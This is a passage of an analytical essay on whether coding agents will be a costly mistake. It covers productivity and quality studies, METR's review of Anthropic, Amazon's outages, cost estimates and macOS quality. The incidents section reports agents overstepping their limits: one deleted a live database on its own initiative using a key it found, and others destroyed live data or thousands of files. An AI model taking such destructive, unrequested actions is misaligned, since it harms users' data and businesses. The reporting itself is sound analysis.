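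*Speed at the Cost of Quality* compared 806 GitHub projects that contained a settings file for Cursor with 1,380 matched projects that never had one. In their first month with Cursor, projects added three to five times as many lines of code as expected, but the gain was gone after two months. Warnings about likely bugs, security holes and messy code rose by 30 per cent, and a score for how hard the code is to follow rose by 42 per cent. Both stayed high.

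That happened mainly because the projects grew. A larger program tends to trigger more warnings from a code checker, whoever wrote it. Once the researchers accounted for size and speed of development, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, and complexity was 9 per cent higher than in comparable projects.

The extra complexity does not fully explain why the speed gain disappeared, either. The researchers estimate that complexity would have to rise by roughly 300 per cent to cancel the boost from Cursor. They think many developers were excited at first, ran into the tool's limits and stopped using it. Projects whose developers were still editing their Cursor settings kept some of the extra speed, which fits this explanation.

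A follow-up paper, *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026), covers agents that submit whole pull requests, including Codex, Devin and Claude Code. Most projects in the study adopted them in the spring and early summer of 2025.

| Average change after adoption | No earlier AI tool found | Already used an AI code editor |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36% | +3% |
| Lines added | +77% | −6% |
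| Warnings | +18% | +19% |
| Complexity | +35% | +43% |

The projects that already had an AI editor seem to have gained little extra speed, while their code became much more complex. But there were only 117 of them, and the rise in their warnings could be due to chance. Their complexity had also begun to diverge from the comparison group's two months before the first agent-written pull request. An agent can't have caused that early divergence unless developers were already using one without leaving a trace.

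A program can have long, tangled functions and still be divided into sensible parts. Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, therefore counted flaws in the overall design of 151 Java projects, 74 of which had adopted agents. Most were circular dependencies. In the online shop, for example, the checkout code might rely on the discount code, which in turn relies on the checkout code, so nobody could change either one alone.

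Over six months, adopters' code grew by 13 per cent more than expected, but the number of design flaws hardly changed. Flaws per thousand lines fell by 6.7 per cent, but Larsen and Moghaddam warn that this doesn't show that agents improve design, because the ratio fell only as a result of the added code. The nearly unchanged number of flaws still counts against Zechner's fear that agents will quickly wreck the structure of a codebase, though six months may be too short for the damage to appear. The researchers did not check whether the added code was useful.

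Some of the damage may be avoidable. Projects can store instructions for agents alongside their code, such as which tests to run and which habits to avoid. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) compared 273 projects that had such files with 236 that did not, all from the study of autonomous agents. Quality suffered less in the projects with instructions. Those projects were also much more popular and active, so more careful developers may explain the difference. But the finding fits SlopCodeBench, where a list of bad habits to avoid made one model's code much less tangled.

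All these projects were public, and most adopted agents older than the ones Hotz tried. The quality measures are indirect, since a warning doesn't necessarily mean there is a bug, and a complicated function may work perfectly for years. The studies support his claim that agents leave work for later, but they don't show that this work costs more than the agents save.

### Copied and discarded code

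GitClear, a company that sells tools for measuring programmers' work, has published well-known reports linking AI to a decline in code quality. Its business depends on managers wanting such measurements. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* points out that GitClear compared code from before and after Copilot arrived, rather than comparing projects that use agents with projects that don't. Any other change in the industry over those years would also look like an effect of AI.

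The academic studies found less copying than the complaints about it suggest. Duplicated lines rose by 7 per cent after projects adopted Cursor and by 8 per cent after projects adopted autonomous agents as their first AI tool, but neither rise was statistically significant. Duplication barely changed in projects that already had an AI editor before adopting agents.

However, the tool behind these figures usually counts a block as duplicated only if at least ten statements in a row, or 100 tokens, are the same. It would miss the online shop's three pasted copies of a short discount check, and three longer versions that did the same job with different code.

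Code churn, the share of new code that is soon rewritten or deleted, is even harder to interpret. Suppose a programmer has an agent build three versions of a shop's checkout page, keeps the best and deletes the other two. Two-thirds of the new code is gone, but the shop has a better page. Churn would be the same if the programmer had deleted the first two versions because they charged customers twice. A rise in churn is a sign of trouble only if discarded experiments don't account for it.

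Reversals are clearer, because developers usually reverse a change when something is wrong with it. At the company that He, Agarwal and colleagues followed, the share of changes that were reversed fell slightly, but pull requests multiplied so much that the number of reversals must have risen a lot. Hotz could cite the rise in number, while his critics could cite the fall in share. The cost to the company depends on how long each bad change stayed in use and what it broke, and neither figure measures those things.

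### Anthropic as a test case

Anthropic relies heavily on coding agents, so it should be in trouble if such reliance soon ruins software companies. Infobae reported in October that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to its securities filing. Each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024.

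These figures come from a company that sells coding agents and was preparing to sell shares. They measure who wrote the code, but not who decided what to build or whether the result was good. An outside check on the company's progress therefore matters more. METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from August to October and interviewed about 15 people there. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment for this work but had free use of Anthropic's models.

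Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks, which are the easiest to score, about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Part of the evidence was an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models.

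METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October. If the pace doubled, AI would have raised it from 1 to about 1.8, and hiring and other changes would account for the rest. If the pace rose only to 1.3, AI would have raised it to about 1.24.

Readers can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers speed up. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions but accepted that they made METR's work harder to check.

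A simple version of Hotz's forecast is that a company that hands its programming to agents soon slows down. Even a modest acceleration counts against this. Anthropic has handed over its programming more thoroughly than almost anyone and seems to be moving faster. The size of the gain also fits the GitHub study. Anthropic's engineers contributed 45 times as much code, but its models improved perhaps twice as quickly, partly because faster programmers still have to wait for training runs and decide which experiments to run.

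The assessment doesn't show whether the code is good. METR was measuring how fast the models improved, and a lot of research code has to work only once. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now try far more ideas. If an agent writes bad code for one of these experiments, the researcher can usually throw it away, which a bank can't do with its payment system. Anthropic's own products are a better test of long-lived code, but Zechner and Anthropic disagree about what the faults in Claude Code show.

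Anthropic is also unusual because its engineers can use models that nobody outside has and can talk to the people who trained them. Its success shows that an organisation can rely heavily on agents without its work soon stalling, but it is much weaker evidence of how an insurer with 30-year-old software and a long queue for code review would fare.

### Weak programmers and large organisations

Hotz assumed that agents multiply the output of the programmers who are least likely to notice a mistake. The GitHub study is the best test of this so far, although it sorted developers by activity rather than skill. The last column below is the product of the two before it.

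| Developers by earlier activity | Commits a week before | Rise with supervised agents | Extra commits a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least active quarter | 0.4 | 217% | 0.9 |
| Second quarter | 1.5 | 113% | 1.7 |
| Third quarter | 4.2 | 79% | 3.3 |
| Most active quarter | 20.7 | 62% | 12.8 |

Hotz was right in percentage terms, if less active developers also tend to be weaker. But those developers had been doing so little that the most active quarter still produced most of the extra work. If half of the commits by the two less active quarters of developers were bad, and a tenth of those by the other two, the share of bad commits would rise only from 12.8 to 13.9 per cent. The number of bad commits would rise by 84 per cent, mostly because everybody was producing more. On these assumptions, a company should worry more about total volume than about its weakest programmers.

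GitHub activity is a poor measure of skill, though, because an excellent engineer who works almost entirely in private code would look inactive. Developers within one company also differ much less in how much code they write than GitHub users do, so a tenfold increase in output from the company's weakest programmers would change its mix of code more than the same increase would on GitHub.

In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) worry about nearly the opposite problem, that uneven uptake of AI could widen gaps in skill and income. They trained a neural network to recognise AI-written Python functions and estimated that AI writes 29 per cent of Python functions in the US. The people who fell behind would be those who use AI least, so they would not be the ones flooding their companies with AI-written code.

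The evidence on large organisations is thinner, but they are not avoiding agents. *Agentic Much?* (2026) estimates that 22 to 29 per cent of 128,018 GitHub projects had adopted them, including projects run by established organisations. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics* reports that larger projects adopted agents at least as often as smaller ones, although the researchers had expected smaller projects to adopt them more often.

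In the study of autonomous agents, the projects that gained no lasting speed were bigger and busier, with a median of 740 pull requests versus 122 in the other group. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that established projects can't merge agents' work as freely, so review and coordination use up the time the agents save. That is close to what Hotz predicted for large companies. But these projects had also used AI editors before and may already have made the easy gains, and the data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

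The result could be better or worse in companies than in open-source projects. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* notes that a company may have compulsory reviews, automatic tests and dedicated quality staff, which could stop problems from building up. It may also order people to keep using a tool that frustrates them. Volunteers who found Cursor disappointing could drop it, and many apparently did, but an engineer whose manager counts AI use can't. If agents turn out to be a costly mistake for large organisations, this inability to stop may be a bigger reason than the slow feedback Hotz describes.

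A proper test needs private code from companies of many sizes. At an AI Engineer conference, Denisov-Blanch presented work by a research group that has collected such data on more than 100,000 engineers at over 600 companies, from startups to large enterprises. The records go back to before each company joined, so the group can compare a company with its own past. But code records alone leave out most of what matters to Hotz's forecast, such as lost customers and the hours people spend dealing with a failure.

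### What developers say about their own work

Companies often rely on staff surveys because asking people is much easier than measuring their work. Anthropic's informal polls show how far the answers can be from the company's results. In October, staff voting with emoji on Slack said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The figure could be roughly right for some tasks, since a person can do one part of a job 12 times faster while the whole company speeds up much less.

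In May, METR (2026) had already criticised a survey that Anthropic used in a risk report. METR said that too few people had answered, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic's framing could have affected the answers. It also doubted that people can judge such things accurately, because developers in its own trial had felt faster when they were slower.

Surveys are better at showing what people do and what they would refuse to give up than at measuring how many errors agents make. Developers know whether they read an agent's code before submitting it, though they may not want to admit that they don't, and they can remember spending an afternoon repairing it. But they can't report an error that nobody has found. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, most people who had left a hidden fault in the code were confident that the code was right. If a survey found that trust in agents was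 rising, the agents might be making fewer mistakes, or their users might be missing more of them.

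## Incidents, and what "most costly" would mean

Nobody can estimate the cost of undiscovered errors. But a few failures involving coding agents have been too big to miss, and the companies concerned have publicly explained some of them. These cases show how an agent's mistake causes a loss, though not how often that happens, since companies don't publish post-mortems of changes that went well.

### Amazon's outages in March 2026

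On 5 March 2026 Amazon's online shop broke down for about six hours. Customers couldn't check out, see prices or open their accounts. Users filed more than 22,000 reports on Downdetector, a website that tracks outages, and Amazon blamed "a software code deployment" (Fortune, 2026). It was one of four severe incidents in a week, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026).

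The Financial Times then obtained a note Amazon had prepared for a 10 March meeting about the outages. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes the note's description of a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each failure spread widely. The note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Roytburg adds that the trend began in the third quarter of 2025, and that somebody deleted the reference to AI before the meeting.

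Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In the incident that involved AI tools, an engineer followed bad advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also wrote that the cause was "unrelated to AI", because its systems had allowed one team's mistake to spread too far.

Those two explanations are hard to reconcile. The old wiki page, the tool that relied on it, the engineer who followed the advice and the systems that failed to contain the damage all contributed. The statement doesn't say which incident this was, so AI may have had nothing to do with the six-hour outage. It also gives no figure for lost sales.

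If Amazon's account is right, this failure was closely related to, but different from, the one Hotz described, in which broken code looks sound. An engineer who opened the wiki page might have noticed how old it was, but a tool can present old information in the same fluent prose as new. Large companies also have more old wikis, and more customers to lose when something breaks.

Reports conflict about what Amazon changed. Ars Technica reported that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes. Amazon called this false and said it had fixed the problem and updated its internal guidance. But CNBC saw a note in which the executive in charge, Dave Treadwell, promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop.

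Amazon had faced a similar dispute in February. The Financial Times had reported that an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud-computing business, followed changes that engineers let Amazon's Kiro coding tool make in December. Amazon's statement, reprinted by ThreatCluster (2026), said that misconfigured access controls can cause problems with any developer tool, and that a second AWS outage described by the newspaper never happened. But Amazon also made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which suggests that review by a second person would have helped in December.

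According to The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*, Amazon says it has seen no compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools, but it has published no data that would let anyone check. A trend of incidents involving AI wouldn't settle the question. If AI assisted with 60 per cent of Amazon's changes and half of its severe incidents, AI-assisted changes would be involved in many incidents but still be safer than the rest.

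### Deleted databases

The most useful post-mortem concerns PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. According to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was working on PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, on 24 April 2026. The agent deleted the live database instead. *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports, from the founder's post on X, that three months of customer data was lost in nine seconds.

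PocketOS rented its database from a hosting company, Railway. Abdelwahab gave Railway's explanation in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Nobody had told the agent to delete anything. It treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem, found an access key (a kind of password for programs) on the user's computer and sent Railway the delete command. The agent's error was the kind LeCun had in mind when he objected to agents that don't predict what their actions will do.

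People had made the error much more dangerous. Railway offered keys that worked for only one project, but the key used here gave access to everything in the account. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in a text copied on Readwise that the company had created the key for routine work on domains and would never have stored it if they had known it could delete live data. Railway gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion made on its website, but a deletion sent by a program took effect immediately. The deletion also hid the recent backups, leaving Crane with one that was three months old.

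Railway had separate disaster backups and recovered the data by 27 April, Tom's Hardware reported. The known harm was disruption to PocketOS and its customers, not permanent data loss. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to commands from programs as well. The delay has little downside and works equally well whether the command comes from an agent, a script or a tired engineer.

The engineer Alexey Grigorev had a similar accident while using Claude Code to update a website. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, traces it to a setup mistake on his new laptop, which caused the automation to misidentify which parts of the system were real. While trying to remove duplicates, the agent destroyed the live site, including a database with years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS. He blamed himself for letting the agent both make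 and carry out the changes, which removed the checks that should have stopped it.

SecurityLab's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (2026), a Russian news report, describes a July incident in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's live database for a test one and destroyed it. The agent had unrestricted permissions, and the backups restored only part of the data. The agent accurately reported what had happened, and the headline quotes it as saying that the database was destroyed and that it was to blame.

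A coding agent also deleted 48,000 files in September, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. A junction looks like an ordinary folder but leads to another one, so a program that empties the junction may delete the other folder's contents. Both accidents happened months after PocketOS's, and Opus 5 is newer than the model in that case, so better models have not ended such mistakes.

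Human engineers make such mistakes too. In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a code-hosting company, deleted data from the wrong database server by hand, and the company then found that several of its backup methods weren't working. Comparing agents with people would require knowing how many jobs each had done. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker. These cases are enough to show that the problem is real, but the list comes from a security vendor and can't be used to calculate a rate.

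The cost also depends heavily on the safeguards. Suppose a company gives agents 200,000 jobs a year, and each job has a one in 100,000 chance of deleting an important database. The company should expect two deletions a year. If it can recover the data in 95 per cent of cases, through a delay before deletion takes effect or a good backup, it will lose data permanently about once every ten years.

These accidents were obvious almost immediately, so they provide little evidence about Hotz's claim that errors are getting harder to see. A near miss at CodeRabbit, which sells code review, fits his claim better. Its vice-president David Loker told Nolan that an assistant had written code that looked perfectly valid but rested on wrong assumptions about the company's systems. The code might have passed a quick review and would then have brought down the live database.

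### What a fair account would include

Even a complete list of accidents would cover only part of the cost. For all software companies together, a fair account would be:

net cost = tools + rework + outages + breaches + lost skills − value of the extra software

The last term includes software that companies finished sooner and software they would otherwise never have made. Each term has to be measured against what would have happened without agents, so an outage that a human programmer would have caused anyway doesn't count.

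Spending on tools is the easiest cost to observe, and Uber is the best-known example. Its chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, told The Information in the spring that the AI budget he thought he would need for 2026 was "blown away already", mostly because of Claude Code. According to Fortune (2026), the budget lasted four months, and Uber had ranked its teams on a leaderboard by how much they used AI. Such a leaderboard encourages spending, since an engineer can move up it by using more AI without finishing any work.

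A budget that runs out early shows that a company misjudged how much its staff would use the tools. Whether the money was well spent depends on what it bought. Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said in May that he could not yet connect the rise in AI use with, say, 25 per cent more useful features for customers, and that this made the costs harder to justify.

Uber then capped each employee's spending at $1,500 a month per coding tool, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). At that cap, one tool costs $18,000 a year. For an engineer who costs $300,000 a year to employ, the tool would pay for itself if it made the engineer's work 6 per cent more valuable and caused no new problems.

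By August Naga was more cheerful. He wrote that Uber had four times as many employees using the most advanced tools and was paying less per token. Rogelberg (2026) notes in *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* that he did not say whether Uber was using more or less computing than before. Total spending can rise even when prices fall. The consultancy Bain found that the cost of a token halved in the year to December 2025 while the number of tokens used grew by 450 per cent. On those figures, total spending rose to 2.75 times its earlier level.

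Rework is harder to measure. In a July 2025 survey by the cloud company Fastly, which Nolan cites, nearly 30 per cent of senior engineers and 17 per cent of junior ones said that fixing AI output used up most of the time it had saved. By their own account, even those engineers saved slightly more time than they lost. An engineer in London described a loss that such a survey can miss. Lower-paid staff at the engineer's company had used AI to build things that often broke, and much better-paid senior engineers had to repair them.

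Loker thinks his industry is adding technical debt three or four times as fast as before, but this is only his impression, and he sells a remedy. CodeRabbit counted 1.7 times as many issues in AI-written pull requests as in human-written ones. That is firmer evidence, but it covers only 470 pull requests, and some of those issues may be trivial.

The security firm Apiiro found about ten times as many security issues among developers who used AI. It counted weaknesses in code rather than breaches, and attackers will never use most of those weaknesses. A fair account must also credit AI with the flaws it helps people find and fix, such as those in PHP. Nobody has estimated the cost of lost skills, which might be nothing for years and then very high in one week, when a system fails and nobody left at the company understands it.

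The value of the extra software may be the largest term and is the least certain. The GitHub study found that releases rose by about 20 per cent among users of supervised agents, but a release can be worth millions or nothing. If an agent helps a company launch a service three months early, and the service earns $1 million a month, the company gains $3 million, which would pay for a lot of tokens and a fair amount of rework.

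### Three earlier mistakes

Hotz named no earlier mistakes for comparison, but three well-known ones have published estimates.

In the 1960s and 1970s, programmers stored years as two digits to save memory, so "00" could mean 1900 or 2000. Organisations spent much of the late 1990s finding and fixing such dates. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's count, and grounded flights around the world. A less visible problem is the null reference, which the British computer scientist Tony Hoare introduced in 1965 as a way for a program to record that something is absent. The online shop's program may crash if it looks up the discount on an order that has none and the programmer forgot to check for that.

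| Episode | Estimated cost | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|
| Year-2000 problem, worldwide | $300 billion to $600 billion | Repairs, as forecast by the research firm Gartner |
| Year-2000 problem, United States | About $100 billion | Repairs from 1995 to 2001, according to the Commerce Department |
| CrowdStrike outage | $5.4 billion | Direct losses of Fortune 500 companies except Microsoft, according to the insurer Parametrix |
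| Null references | About $1 billion | Errors and crashes over some 40 years, as guessed by Hoare in 2009 |

These figures don't measure the same thing. The year-2000 figures are mostly the price of preventing damage, and nobody can observe the damage that would otherwise have happened. Some of the money also bought new systems that companies would soon have needed anyway. Parametrix left out smaller companies, public services and most of the world outside the United States. Lost sales are also hard to distinguish from delayed ones, since a customer who can't check out on Thursday may come back on Friday. Hoare's billion was a round number in the title of a talk, and the true cost could be many times higher.

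The threshold Hotz has in mind for "most costly" therefore matters a lot. If 300,000 programmers each used one tool up to Uber's limit, they would spend $5.4 billion in a year, the same as the estimated CrowdStrike losses. But they would have chosen to spend that money and would have received something for it, unlike CrowdStrike's customers.

The two-digit year shows how a mistake can be expensive and still worth making. It saved memory for decades, when memory was extremely expensive, and the cost of fixing it came at the end. That cost alone is not enough to determine whether the savings were larger.

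Agents could turn out the same way. In an invented example, 5 million programmers use them, and each spends $18,000 a year on tools and causes an extra $10,000 a year of repairs and outages. The gross cost is $140 billion a year, and the three-year total is well within Gartner's range for the year-2000 problem. The world still gains $35 billion a year if the extra software is worth $35,000 a year per programmer, but it loses $15 billion a year if the software is worth only $25,000. A fairly small error in valuing the software can therefore decide whether agents were a mistake at all.

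Hotz could also be right even if agents produce a net gain, if the cost of a mistake is measured against the best available alternative. If careful adoption would have been worth $100 billion a year and careless adoption is worth $35 billion, carelessness costs $65 billion a year, even though every company might report a profit from its agents. This reading fits his remark that the key is "knowing when to use it and when not to". But it changes his forecast from a warning against adopting agents to a warning against adopting them badly, which many of his critics would accept.

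### Will macOS get better or worse?

Hotz asked one concrete question on his blog, *the singularity is nearer*. He had heard that Apple was pushing AI on all its engineers, and he wondered whether macOS would get better or worse in the next two years. That period ends in May 2028.

Apple's engineers use AI, though it is unclear how much of macOS it writes. MacRumors' *Apple Partners With Anthropic for Claude-Powered AI Coding Platform* (2025) reported that Apple was slowly giving its staff a version of Xcode, its programming software, with Claude built in. A year later, some teams in its software engineering organisation had large budgets for Claude Code. Apple was also sending fewer than 200 Siri engineers to a multi-week AI coding course, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple to send Siri engineers to multi-week AI coding bootcamp*. Around the end of April 2026, Apple accidentally shipped an update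 to its Support app that still contained instruction files for Claude. None of this confirms that Apple was pushing AI on every engineer.

Hotz chose a low starting point, since macOS 26 (Tahoe) had come out to harsh reviews in September 2025. Each year the journalist Jason Snell asks a panel of writers, developers and other Apple watchers to rate the company from 1 to 5. In Snell's *Apple in 2025*, 56 people gave the Mac an average of 3.5, down from 4.2 a year earlier, although they loved the hardware. Their score for the quality of Apple's operating systems fell from 3.4 to 2.7, according to Particle.news' *Six Colors Report Card Finds Apple Hardware Strong as Software Scores Sink*.

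Much of the anger was about Tahoe's new visual design, which agents are unlikely to have chosen, but Tahoe also had ordinary bugs. The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2025) listed five serious ones in macOS 26.1, three of them new. Another, which kept the contents of some text files out of searches, seemed to be more than seven years old, so Apple was shipping long-lasting bugs before it had coding agents.

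macOS 27 (Golden Gate), the first new version in Hotz's period, came out on 14 September 2026. According to MacStories, Apple concentrated on refining the design and on hundreds of changes to improve performance, with few big new features. After such a badly received release, that should make macOS better whether or not agents help. But some users' trackpad gestures have not worked properly since release day. The Eclectic Light Company's *Golden Gate* (2026) discussed the fault on 20 November and expressed hope for a fix by Christmas. Nothing published connects the fault with AI-written code.

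Snell's survey is a convenient way to score the question because its questions have stayed much the same for years. If he keeps to his schedule, the 2026 and 2027 results should both be out before the deadline. But his panel mixes opinions about design with experience of bugs, so one unpopular redesign can outweigh many bug fixes. A stricter test would run the same few hundred everyday tasks on the same Macs, using the versions of macOS from May 2026 and May 2028, and count the failures. Apple could add crash rates and the time it takes to fix a serious bug, which outsiders can't see.

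Even a clear result would not establish the cause. Apple had begun giving its engineers Claude before Tahoe came out, so the starting version may already contain AI-written code. Managers also decide how to divide time between repairs and new features, and that choice could easily matter more than whether people or agents write the code. To separate the effects, Apple would have to compare the parts of macOS where agents did most of the work with similar parts where they did little. By May 2028 it should have released one more major version, macOS 28, and agents may well have written a larger share of it.
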